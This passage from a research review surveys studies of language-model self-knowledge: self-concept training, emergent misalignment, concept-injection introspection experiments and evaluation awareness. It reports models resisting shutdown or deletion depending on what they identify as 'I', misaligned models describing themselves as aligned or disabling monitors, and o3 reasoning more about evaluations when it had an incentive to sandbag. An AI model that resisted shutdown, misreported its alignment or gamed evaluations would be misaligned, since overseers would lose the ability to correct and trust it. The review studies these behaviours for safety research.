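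A self-description can become accurate in this way without being specific to the model. The average correlation between the three models' preferences among about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. The models had become more alike, so their self-descriptions would probably contain less information about how they differed.

Hao and Ho (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five models on statements about what "I" refers to when the model uses it. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the current running process, the whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to exclude preferences, intentions and value judgements.

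The definitions still affected the models' choices. Versions that had learned "I am my weights" rejected a plan to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Versions that identified with the running process objected to ending it 52 points more often. For versions that identified with their goals, the increase was only 8 points. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training hadn't simply made them resist change.

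In 74% of cases, the versions that identified with their weights accepted having their current deployment shut down and its weights deleted if an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. These were answers about hypothetical situations, and a model could reach many of them by applying the definition it had learned. But the same models learned five conflicting definitions of "I", and each definition influenced their choices. A model's account of what it is can therefore affect its behaviour without being something the model discovered about itself.

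### When misalignment disrupts a model's identity

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects self-knowledge in GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B.

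The researchers asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, checked whether it named itself or its developer correctly, and grouped answers with similar meanings. The original models' answers fell into one or two groups. Most of the misaligned models gave dozens of kinds of answer and often got their identity wrong. Identity leakage can also cause a wrong name, but it wouldn't explain so much variety. One exception, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, still answered normally until the researchers asked it to reply as a Python string.

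The team also had the models pick out their own summaries from pairs. Accuracy was close to 50% after almost all of the harmful training. General damage to the models' abilities may explain some of this, but probably not all, because after training on bad medical advice, Qwen got better at an unrelated word-counting task while its self-recognition fell to about chance.

#### Reversing and preventing misalignment

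Tagade and colleagues then tried self-recognition training as a treatment. Each of the 2,000 training examples contained an article, the model's own summary, a summary by Claude 2.1, and a label identifying which summary the model had written. For comparison, they trained on correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general-knowledge questions instead. They measured misalignment with four tests, including whether the model would disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

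Every treatment lowered the average misalignment score of a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on unpopular artistic tastes, from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The original model scored 0.03. Restoring self-recognition therefore isn't necessary for reversing misalignment, and on Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four treatments.

The results were better when the treatment came before the harmful training. On GPT-4.1, only self-recognition training lowered the scores on all four tests. Training on correct advice made the model less truthful, and when Qwen was later trained on risky financial advice, it became more misaligned than it did with no treatment. Self-recognition training wasn't always the best treatment, but it never made the results substantially worse.

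The protection might arise because learning to recognise its own summaries strengthens the model's normal character, as Tagade and colleagues propose. However, the other summary always came from Claude 2.1, so the model could have learned to reject Claude 2.1's style without learning anything about its own, and the protection might come from practising a harmless comparison task. Training a model to pick out a third model's summaries would test this.

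To test whether confusion about identity causes misalignment, the team assigned the authorship labels at random. Training on these labels made Qwen and Seed more misaligned, whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so there are no measurements for them. The result is suggestive, but the study has no control with random labels on a task unrelated to authorship. Teaching a model to give arbitrary answers to a question that has a right answer could do harm whatever the question is about.

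#### Misalignment through self-descriptions

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on the misaligned GPT-4.1's answers to questions about itself. The original became slightly more misaligned than the model that had written the answers. Self-descriptions written by the normal GPT-4.1 had no such effect. As with subliminal learning, training on text from an altered copy of a model can pass on the alteration, although here the answers may have openly expressed the misalignment.

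Tagade and colleagues also reduced misalignment by mixing self-descriptions into the harmful training data. The self-descriptions worked better than the same amount of ordinary instruction data. The comparison doesn't show whether this was because they were about the model or because the model wrote them. Training a model on its own earlier text tends to preserve its behaviour, so ordinary answers written by GPT-4.1 might have worked too.

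### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

A harmful model that describes itself honestly and from knowledge of its own behaviour should call itself harmful. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that whether harmful models do so depends on their training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it resembled a clearly aligned AI system or a clearly misaligned one.

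Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet these last three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions when the researchers asked each question ten times and kept the worst answer. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

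This is compatible with the insecure-code experiment, in which the model correctly called its code insecure, because a model can describe the specific habit it learned and still be wrong about its wider behaviour. Models that call themselves misaligned may not have better self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has taken on a malicious character can answer as that character would, without drawing on any knowledge of itself.

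The study's recognition test supports this reading. Each model saw its own answer next to an alternative, one harmful and the other harmless, and had to choose the one it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model chose correctly for 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones, close to the 100% and 0% it would have scored by always picking the harmless answer. The model trained on financial advice did roughly the opposite, choosing correctly for 99% of its harmful answers but no more often than chance for its harmless ones. Both models seem to pick the answer that suits their character.

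Weckauff and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that tracked harmful behaviour and self-assessed misalignment. The two were nearly unrelated in every model. If one vector controlled both a model's behaviour and its self-description, they should change together. This preliminary analysis therefore suggests that the single-vector account of risky choices doesn't apply to every trait.

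### The effect of chat formatting

The formatting of a question can change what a model writes about itself. Assistants normally receive messages inside a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight post-trained models (1 to 9 billion parameters) about themselves with and without the template, and used another model to classify their answers.

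| Condition | Denies or limits its inner life ("I'm just an AI") | Claims experience ("I feel") |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 12% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained models without the template | 36% | 15% |
| Post-trained models with the template | 53% | 1% |

When Gemma 2 9B was asked with the template what it feels like to be itself, it replied that it had no feelings. Without the template, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me". The weights were the same both times, so at least one of these answers isn't a reliable report of what the model is.

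Maczan reproduced part of the template's effect by adding a vector to the activations of three models. Without a template, Llama 3.1 8B included disclaimers in 33% of its answers. Adding the vector raised this to 53%, about the same as with the template (52%). Gemma and Qwen also reached or exceeded their rates with the template. A random vector of the same size had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points, so the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

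Maczan calls the template a switch, which is a little strong for a change from 36% to 53%. Removing the template also removes the markers that show the assistant is speaking, so the model may be less likely to answer as the Assistant persona, and "I feel" may come from another character it is imitating. Researchers who compare self-descriptions before and after training therefore need to keep the format the same, and ideally repeat the comparison without the template.

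## Reports about internal states

Researchers have no way to check a model's statement that it has no feelings, or that data flows through it like a river. They can instead ask about states they control or can measure. For example, they can insert a concept into the network and ask the model whether it notices anything, or ask it which expert a router chose and compare its answer with the router's actual choice.

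### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted concepts into the activations of Claude models, a technique known as concept injection. For the concept "bread", the experiment works like this:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average activations from those for "bread". The result is a vector $v$ that represents bread.
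3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
4. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, software adds the vector to the activations $h$ at one layer, so that they become $h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.
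5. Another model grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, report a thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the production Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials.

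In many failed trials, Claude denied detecting an injected thought, though some denials mentioned the concept. After an injection of "oceans", it replied that it detected no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections made it talk about the concept without reporting anything odd, and the strongest produced garbled text. When Claude succeeded, it often added details that the experiment can't confirm, such as that the thought felt intrusive or unnatural.

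Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | The model claims to know something that it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would change. | The model calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training. |
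| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. | After several sentences about cats, the model infers that it has cats on its mind. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words. | The model begins "I am thinking about", and an injected vector makes "love" the likeliest next word. |

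Injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher changes the state and observes whether the report changes. The timing rule tests internality, because a model that reports a thought before mentioning bread can't have inferred the thought from its own mention of bread. The evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. A bread vector should make the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it should make "yes, I detect a thought" more likely, so the model seems to need a further step, which Lindsey doesn't directly show takes place.

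One alternative explanation is that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and the same vectors didn't make it answer yes more often. Another explanation is that claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way for Claude to bring up the injected concept. But when the prompt invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

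In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude was reading an unrelated sentence. Claude could copy out the sentence when asked to, and when Lindsey instead asked what it was thinking about, it could name the concept well above chance. An injection therefore doesn't act simply like an extra word in the prompt.

### The role of preference training

The pretrained models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and none of them did better than chance. Post-training therefore seems to matter, but the Claude models differ in too many ways to tell which part of it matters.

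*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Lindsey and colleagues, tested whether Olmo's public checkpoints could detect injected thoughts. It subtracted the false alarm rate from the detection rate, because a model that often reports a thought after an injection may do so just as often without one. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, for instance, reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one.

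To isolate the cause, they also took Olmo's SFT checkpoint and trained it further in different ways, using 5,000 of the preference pairs:

| Model | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) | Detects and names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
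| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT checkpoint, then SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Base model, then DPO without SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |

DPO produced the ability even without SFT, but training the model to imitate the preferred answers did not, so the comparison between a better and a worse answer seems to matter most. The subject of the answers hardly mattered. The ability remained when any one subject area was removed, and each area produced it to some extent on its own.

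Olmo gains this ability before it trains on its own attempts. It also learns this without labelled facts about itself, because the preference pairs weren't about injected thoughts.

After SFT on the preferred answers, however, the model detected and named the concept in 4.6% of injected trials (last column of the table), more than the official DPO checkpoint did. The SFT models also raised many false alarms. Part of what DPO teaches may therefore be when to say there was no injection, rather than a new way to detect injections.

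Later training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. At one strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts may deny them even when its activations contain evidence of an injection.

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added to Gemma's activations at every step, on 8,000 examples labelled with whether a concept had been injected and which one. Detection of 100 new concepts rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The labels are data about the model, but they probably didn't create its ability to detect injections. The researchers think the vector mostly makes Gemma more assertive about reporting what it already detects.

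### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues also traced the detection process through Gemma's layers, by breaking the activations down into features that respond to particular patterns. They found two important groups:

- "Gate" features in later layers are active by default and push the model toward answering no.
- "Evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to certain kinds of change, and together they suppress the gates.

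When the team set the gates in an injected trial back to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from injected trials into ordinary ones, Gemma reported thoughts that weren't there up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it.

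Detection can't be explained only by some concept vectors happening to point in a "yes" direction. The team took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, first as A − B and then as B − A. These are exact opposites, so if detection depended on one direction, at most one of them could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. One direction still explains a good deal of the detection. When the team took an easily detected concept's vector and replaced its component along that direction with that of a concept Gemma usually missed, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%.

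The main gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds at least part of this mechanism. But all the detailed evidence comes from Gemma, while the best evidence on training stages comes from Olmo. Nobody has shown that DPO builds the same circuit in Olmo, or explained why comparing pairs of answers would build one.

### A failed replication on Llama

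An independent attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. It used two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters. Weak injections had no visible effect on the replies, and strong ones made Llama name the concept in the middle of nonsense.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts and got a different result. At layer 30 of 126, Llama detected 31.7% of injections and named the right concept in 12.9% of trials. But it detected only 4.3% of injections at layer 70 and named the right concept in only 0.7% of trials at layer 80.

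This probably explains much of the disagreement. The failed attempt injected concepts at layer 84 because the best layer in Claude had been about two thirds of the way through, and its follow-up tests used layers 70, 90 and 100. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent replies when calculating their rates, and the failed attempt used a compressed version of Llama. The failed attempt therefore shows that settings from one model may not work on another, but it doesn't show that Llama lacks the ability.

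### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that a model can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. In their tests, Qwen3-235B made 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% of which were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess, though it made up a smaller share. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, and were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept.

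Three experiments also support this account. When the researchers edited the earlier conversation so that the model appeared to have said the injected word, such as "Bread" instead of "Ok", the models got much better at naming the concept but only somewhat better at detecting the injection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, sometimes about 43 words in, compared with about 12 for the wrong guess "apple".

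These results affect how to interpret Lindsey's 20% figure. His injections continued throughout the reply, so even if Claude detected the change through introspection, it may have named the right word only because the vector kept making that word more likely.

Tests of detection need careful controls. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At layers where the two rates differed clearly, Qwen still made some strange claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that there is a real effect at these layers.

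#### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

A model's answers can also understate what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed them before asking the model about the injection. Any sign of the injection therefore had to come from the model's cache of earlier tokens. The team measured the probability the model assigned to "yes" rather than sampling answers.

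At first the injection seemed to barely change the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then added a document that explained how a model could get information from its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

The intermediate layers contained a much stronger signal. The team used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token that layer favours. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that training can suppress reports, although the models and methods differ.

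Prompts clearly have a large effect on a model's ability to introspect, but apparently not because they give it an accurate account of how it works. The explanation raised Qwen's balanced accuracy to about 70%, but accuracy was 84% when the document was meaningless filler text and the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

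Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the injected concept can be recovered. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a list of nine concepts, the late layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Under the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information about which concept the team had injected, which random noise can't explain.

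Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can remain in the cache and make its name more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Having the model choose from a list doesn't rule this out, because a model with a leftover tendency to talk about death would pick "death" whether or not it recognised the injected thought.

### Causal bypassing

Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then says that it likes risk. The training could have caused the behaviour and the statement separately, in which case the statement would be true without depending on the model's disposition. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention changes an internal state and also produces an accurate report of it, but the state doesn't cause the report. Concept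 injection is the only experiment they know of that effectively rules this out.

A model's report that it detects an injected thought is better evidence that it registers an internal change than its ability to name the thought. Injecting a vector for bread can directly make a model say "bread", but the vector has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. It is therefore harder to see how the vector could make the model say "I detect an injected thought" without the model registering some change.

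An injection could still affect the answer indirectly, for example by making the model less sure of its usual "no". Macar and colleagues describe a test by Godet in which injections shifted Mistral-22B's answers toward "yes" by a similar amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or whether 1 + 1 = 3. But Godet later found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers. *Introspection or entropy* also compares the question about thoughts with unrelated factual ones, and argues that current open models fail the criteria of internality and metacognitive representation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on simple factual questions, a shift of up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and a shift of up to 39.1 points on questions about injection. So a bias toward "yes" probably accounts for some of the effect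 in some models, and the size of the bias depends on the question and the settings.

The injection could also make ordinary words in the prompt surprising to the model, which might then report that something is odd. The report would still depend on a change inside the network, but the model would be responding to a side effect of the injection, much as a person with a fever might notice that the room feels cold. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that a mechanism like this explains some but not all of the behaviour.

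Detection is therefore good evidence that some models' reports can depend on a disturbance in their activations, but much weaker evidence that a model can tell what it is "thinking" about. This kind of disturbance also never occurs in normal use, so detecting it doesn't show whether models can report their ordinary states.

### Labels from the same forward pass

Geiping trained models to report states that arise whenever they process text. He asked them about the routing of tokens to experts, the probabilities of possible next tokens, and the predictions that the logit lens shows at intermediate layers.

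As with labels about behaviour, the correct answers change as the model learns. Suppose the router sends the word "cat" in some sentence to expert 12, and the developers store "12" as the label. A thousand updates later, the router sends the same word to expert 7. Nothing in the model's current computation corresponds to 12, so the model can only match the label by learning that "cat" often goes with 12. Stale labels teach the model to guess from the text instead of using its internal state.

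Geiping avoids this by taking each label from the same forward pass (one run through the network) that the model learns from. The model processes a text, a question about one of the text's tokens, and a template for the answer, while software records the router's choice at that token. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give that choice as its answer. In a second stage, the model writes its own replies in conversation, and the labels again come from the current network.

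Even if the labels are correct, the model might learn that "cat" usually goes to a particular expert. To discourage this, Geiping keeps a table of the most common answer for each combination of token, question and layer. If the table predicts an example's label, that example gets a tenth of the normal weight in training. The table also serves as a baseline, because a model that has learned only such associations shouldn't do much better than the table.

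These are some of the results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the small model in which Geiping tested all the questions:

| Question about a given token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which token did you think most likely to follow, apart from the one that did? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was your prediction of the next token? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Which expert came third, or at some other rank? | 8.6% | 26.5% |
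| What probability did you give the token that came next? | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| Which tokens did an intermediate layer favour? | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| At which layer did your final prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the routing weight did the top expert get? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The model learned to report its next-token predictions fairly well, but it made little progress at reporting shares of routing weight or the layer where its prediction settled. Among the routing questions, it did best at naming the top-ranked expert. On a harder set of these questions, where the table gave the wrong answer, the model was still right 44.7% of the time.

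Labels changed during training in most of the domains, and when they did, the trained model usually gave the new answer. This shows that stored labels would have become outdated, but not how much harm they would have done.

#### Reading a state or working it out again

The text almost completely determines which experts a router chooses. A model could therefore work out its routing from the text, without reading a record of the router's choices. Geiping's definition allows this because it requires only that the report follow the state, by any pathway.

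Near ties between experts can help show whether the model has access to the router's choice or infers it from the text. When two experts are nearly tied, small rounding differences can make the router choose differently for the same text, depending on whether the software processes it alone or with other texts. In these cases, the model usually named one of the two tied experts but did no better than chance at identifying which one the router had picked. This is evidence against a precise readout of the router's choice, though a slightly noisy readout would also fail on near ties.

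In another test, he forced the router to choose different experts. In most versions of this test, the model reported the changed routing more accurately than chance, even though it had never trained on such changes. It failed when a completely random expert replaced the top one.

#### Effects on other kinds of self-knowledge

Learning to report these states didn't make the model more aware of its situation overall. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, it scored 42.4% before training and between 39.4% and 41.5% afterwards, depending on the questions and the stage of training. On the same dataset, the routing model made fewer claims that would fit only a person with a body and did slightly better on questions about introspection and evaluation.

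The training didn't produce reliable detection of injected concepts either. After training on questions about next-token probabilities, the model reported an injection in 20.6% of trials with an injection and 34.9% of trials without one. It learned to state its uncertainty about the next token, but became slightly worse at assigning more confidence to its correct trivia answers than to its wrong ones. A model can evidently learn to report one internal quantity without using it for related judgements. The results might differ if developers included such questions throughout post-training.

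### Training a model to explain a frozen copy

Researchers have also trained models on explanations of what particular parts of a network do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept a "target" model frozen and fine-tuned an "explainer" on facts about it. The explainer could start as a copy of the target or a different model. Both explainers get the same training examples, so comparing them lets the researchers test for privileged access.

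The examples covered three tasks:

- Describe which inputs activate a given feature, such as "city names".
- Predict what happens when researchers replace some activations. For instance, would "Paris is the capital of" still lead to "France" after they insert activations from a sentence about Rome?
- Predict how an answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B".

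On the second task, Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right prediction about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same facts about Qwen. On the third task, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama scored 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9% on these tasks, so it needed the labels. Llama did better when the task was to describe Llama's own features, so Qwen's advantage isn't simply that it explains better in general.

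However, models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B described its features just as well as it did. A grading model compared the descriptions with reference ones and gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 76.2 out of 100. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1, while Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping between the 70B model's activations and those of the smaller model. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. This fits the earlier objection that a model's advantage in predicting itself may come from similarity alone.

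The similarity also made learning more efficient. With 0.8% of the features in the training set, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures. Qwen's final scores were lower, and it reached only 24% to 66% of them. This efficiency could be useful to researchers who need to label features, even if it isn't introspection in a strong sense.

The set-up differs from introspection in two ways. In the first two tasks, the explainer receives activations from the frozen target model as if they were a word in its prompt, so it interprets a supplied vector rather than monitoring its own processing. Training also changes the explainer but not the target, so the explainer is, strictly speaking, learning to describe an earlier copy of itself.

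### Explanations that follow the current model

Guo and colleagues studied what happens when the copy and the current model differ. Their models learned from old labels, or even from another model's, and still explained their own current behaviour better (see the section on predicting behaviour). This seems to conflict with Geiping's warning about stale labels.

The two findings are probably compatible. Guo and colleagues penalised drift in the model's behaviour, and even a fairly weak penalty kept most of their labels correct. They also asked about answers the model could already produce, and their experiments suggest that explaining an answer reuses the computation that produces it. By contrast, nothing required the model to describe its router choices before Geiping's training. A few wrong labels may do little harm when the model already has an easy way to reach the right answer, but much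 more when it still has to learn one.

The explanations also adapted when other training changed the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues combined explanation training with four ordinary kinds of data, including real conversations with users and warm, empathetic replies that make models more sycophantic. Each kind changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the original, although no labels described the change. The model also explained its new behaviour better than a version that had received only the explanation training did.

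If this holds more widely, developers could collect labels about a model once and reuse them as training continues, or borrow labels from a similar model. It isn't yet clear when this would be safe, because Guo and colleagues' tests with different learning rates suggest that it depends on more than how closely the labels match the model's current behaviour.

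## Awareness of being tested or trained

Olmo 3 shows signs of recognising its own text and detecting injected concepts before it trains on its own attempts. Evaluation awareness, or recognising that the current input is a test, develops differently. Olmo mentions the possibility of a test increasingly often during RLVR, and OpenAI has seen a similar rise in its own models during reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether these models learn more about their circumstances or just talk about them more.

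Most of the evidence concerns verbalised awareness. To detect it, a judge model reads another model's reasoning and flags any passage about whether the situation is a test.

### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) had Olmo checkpoints answer the same 444 prompts eight times each. The prompts came from five safety benchmarks, with 100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm. They include plainly harmful requests, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and tasks that would misuse a model that can operate software.

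| Stage | How often the reasoning mentions a test | Main author of the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 1.2% at the last checkpoint | People |
| SFT | High from early on, then slightly lower | DeepSeek R1 (on safety prompts) |
| DPO | Much lower | Two Qwen3 models |
| RLVR | Rises about 1.5-fold on average, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress | Olmo |

The table simplifies the start of the rise. The Olmo team's released base model had some further training after the last pretraining checkpoint, and its rate was already roughly 15%. Most of that increase seems to come from a late stage of training on long documents.

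Bharadwaj and Kirk explain the SFT result as Olmo copying the habit. They had the judge read the training answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. DeepSeek R1's answers, which Olmo learned to imitate in SFT, mentioned a possible test 21% of the time. These answers are about R1's situation, so Olmo could learn to write "maybe they're testing me" from them without recognising anything about its own.

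The drop in DPO is harder to explain. The preferred answers mentioned a test 8% of the time and the rejected ones 1.6%. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate falls because 8% is well below 21%. But DPO trains on the contrast within each pair. If mentions occur independently in the two answers, 7.9% of pairs (0.08 × 0.984) have one only in the preferred answer, and 1.5% (0.016 × 0.92) have one only in the rejected answer. This difference alone should make DPO increase the rate. The two sets of answers also differ in many other ways, so the drop may be a side effect of something else that Olmo learned from them.

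The drop may also depend on the prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, and collected three replies to each. A judge scored every reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). The table gives the share of replies that scored above 0:

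| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After RLVR | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The 32-billion-parameter model shows no drop after DPO here. Nearly all the replies that scored above 0 after SFT got only a 1, the score for weak or ambiguous signs. Still, both studies found a rise in SFT and another in RLVR, even though they used different prompts and judges.

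#### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

The cleanest comparison is between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, two releases of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. They share a base model and the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), working at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, found that the rate of verbalised awareness nearly doubled between the two. Bharadwaj and Kirk followed up by measuring ten training checkpoints, from step 50 to step 2,300.

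More training on its own attempts therefore made Olmo mention tests more often. But reinforcement learning could do this without teaching the model anything about its situation. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts mention a possible test, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If the model trains only on its successful attempts, the share of mentions becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.5} = 5.9\%$$

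After four such rounds it is 9.8%, nearly double. The mentions might correlate with success because thinking about the checker helps, or only because careful reasoning tends to include them. The Olmo team hasn't released the attempts from RLVR, so outsiders can't see which kinds of reasoning earned rewards.

The rate is also an incomplete measure of how well a model recognizes tests, because every prompt in these experiments is a test. A model that started mentioning testing more often on all prompts would look more aware. Suppose a model used to mention testing in 3% of tests and 0.5% of real requests, and now does so in 6% and 1%. A mention is still six times as likely in a test as in a real request, so the model has become no better at telling the two apart. Running the same Olmo checkpoints on real users' messages would help distinguish better recognition of tests from a general increase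 in mentions.

### Metagaming in OpenAI's models

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studies the broader habit of reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that the scenario itself doesn't mention. The paper calls this "metagaming", after the tabletop-game term for using knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it hasn't concluded that it is in an evaluation.

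Their main evidence comes from the part of o3's training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning model's capabilities, before any safety or alignment training. Over this period, the share of responses on alignment tests in which the model recognised that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, as Schoen and colleagues first reported in 2025. The model hadn't trained on environments like these tests. More recent training runs at OpenAI have also shown increases in metagaming.

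On tests of its engineering ability, the model never said it was in an alignment test at any point in this training, although broader metagaming increased there too. So the o3 result is better evidence than the Olmo rates that a model can tell alignment tests from other tests.

Another experiment suggests that a model's incentives, as well as its knowledge, affect how much it reasons about being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring *below* the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. Since the model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, the difference must come from whether that fact was worth reasoning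 about.

Much of this reasoning was also confused or wrong. o3 sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. In one published example, it incorrectly answered a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset about whether its developers were using the question to oversee its behaviour. The evaluation group METR reported a similar problem in GPT-5, a later model, which sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased how much o3 thought about graders far more than it improved the accuracy of those thoughts.

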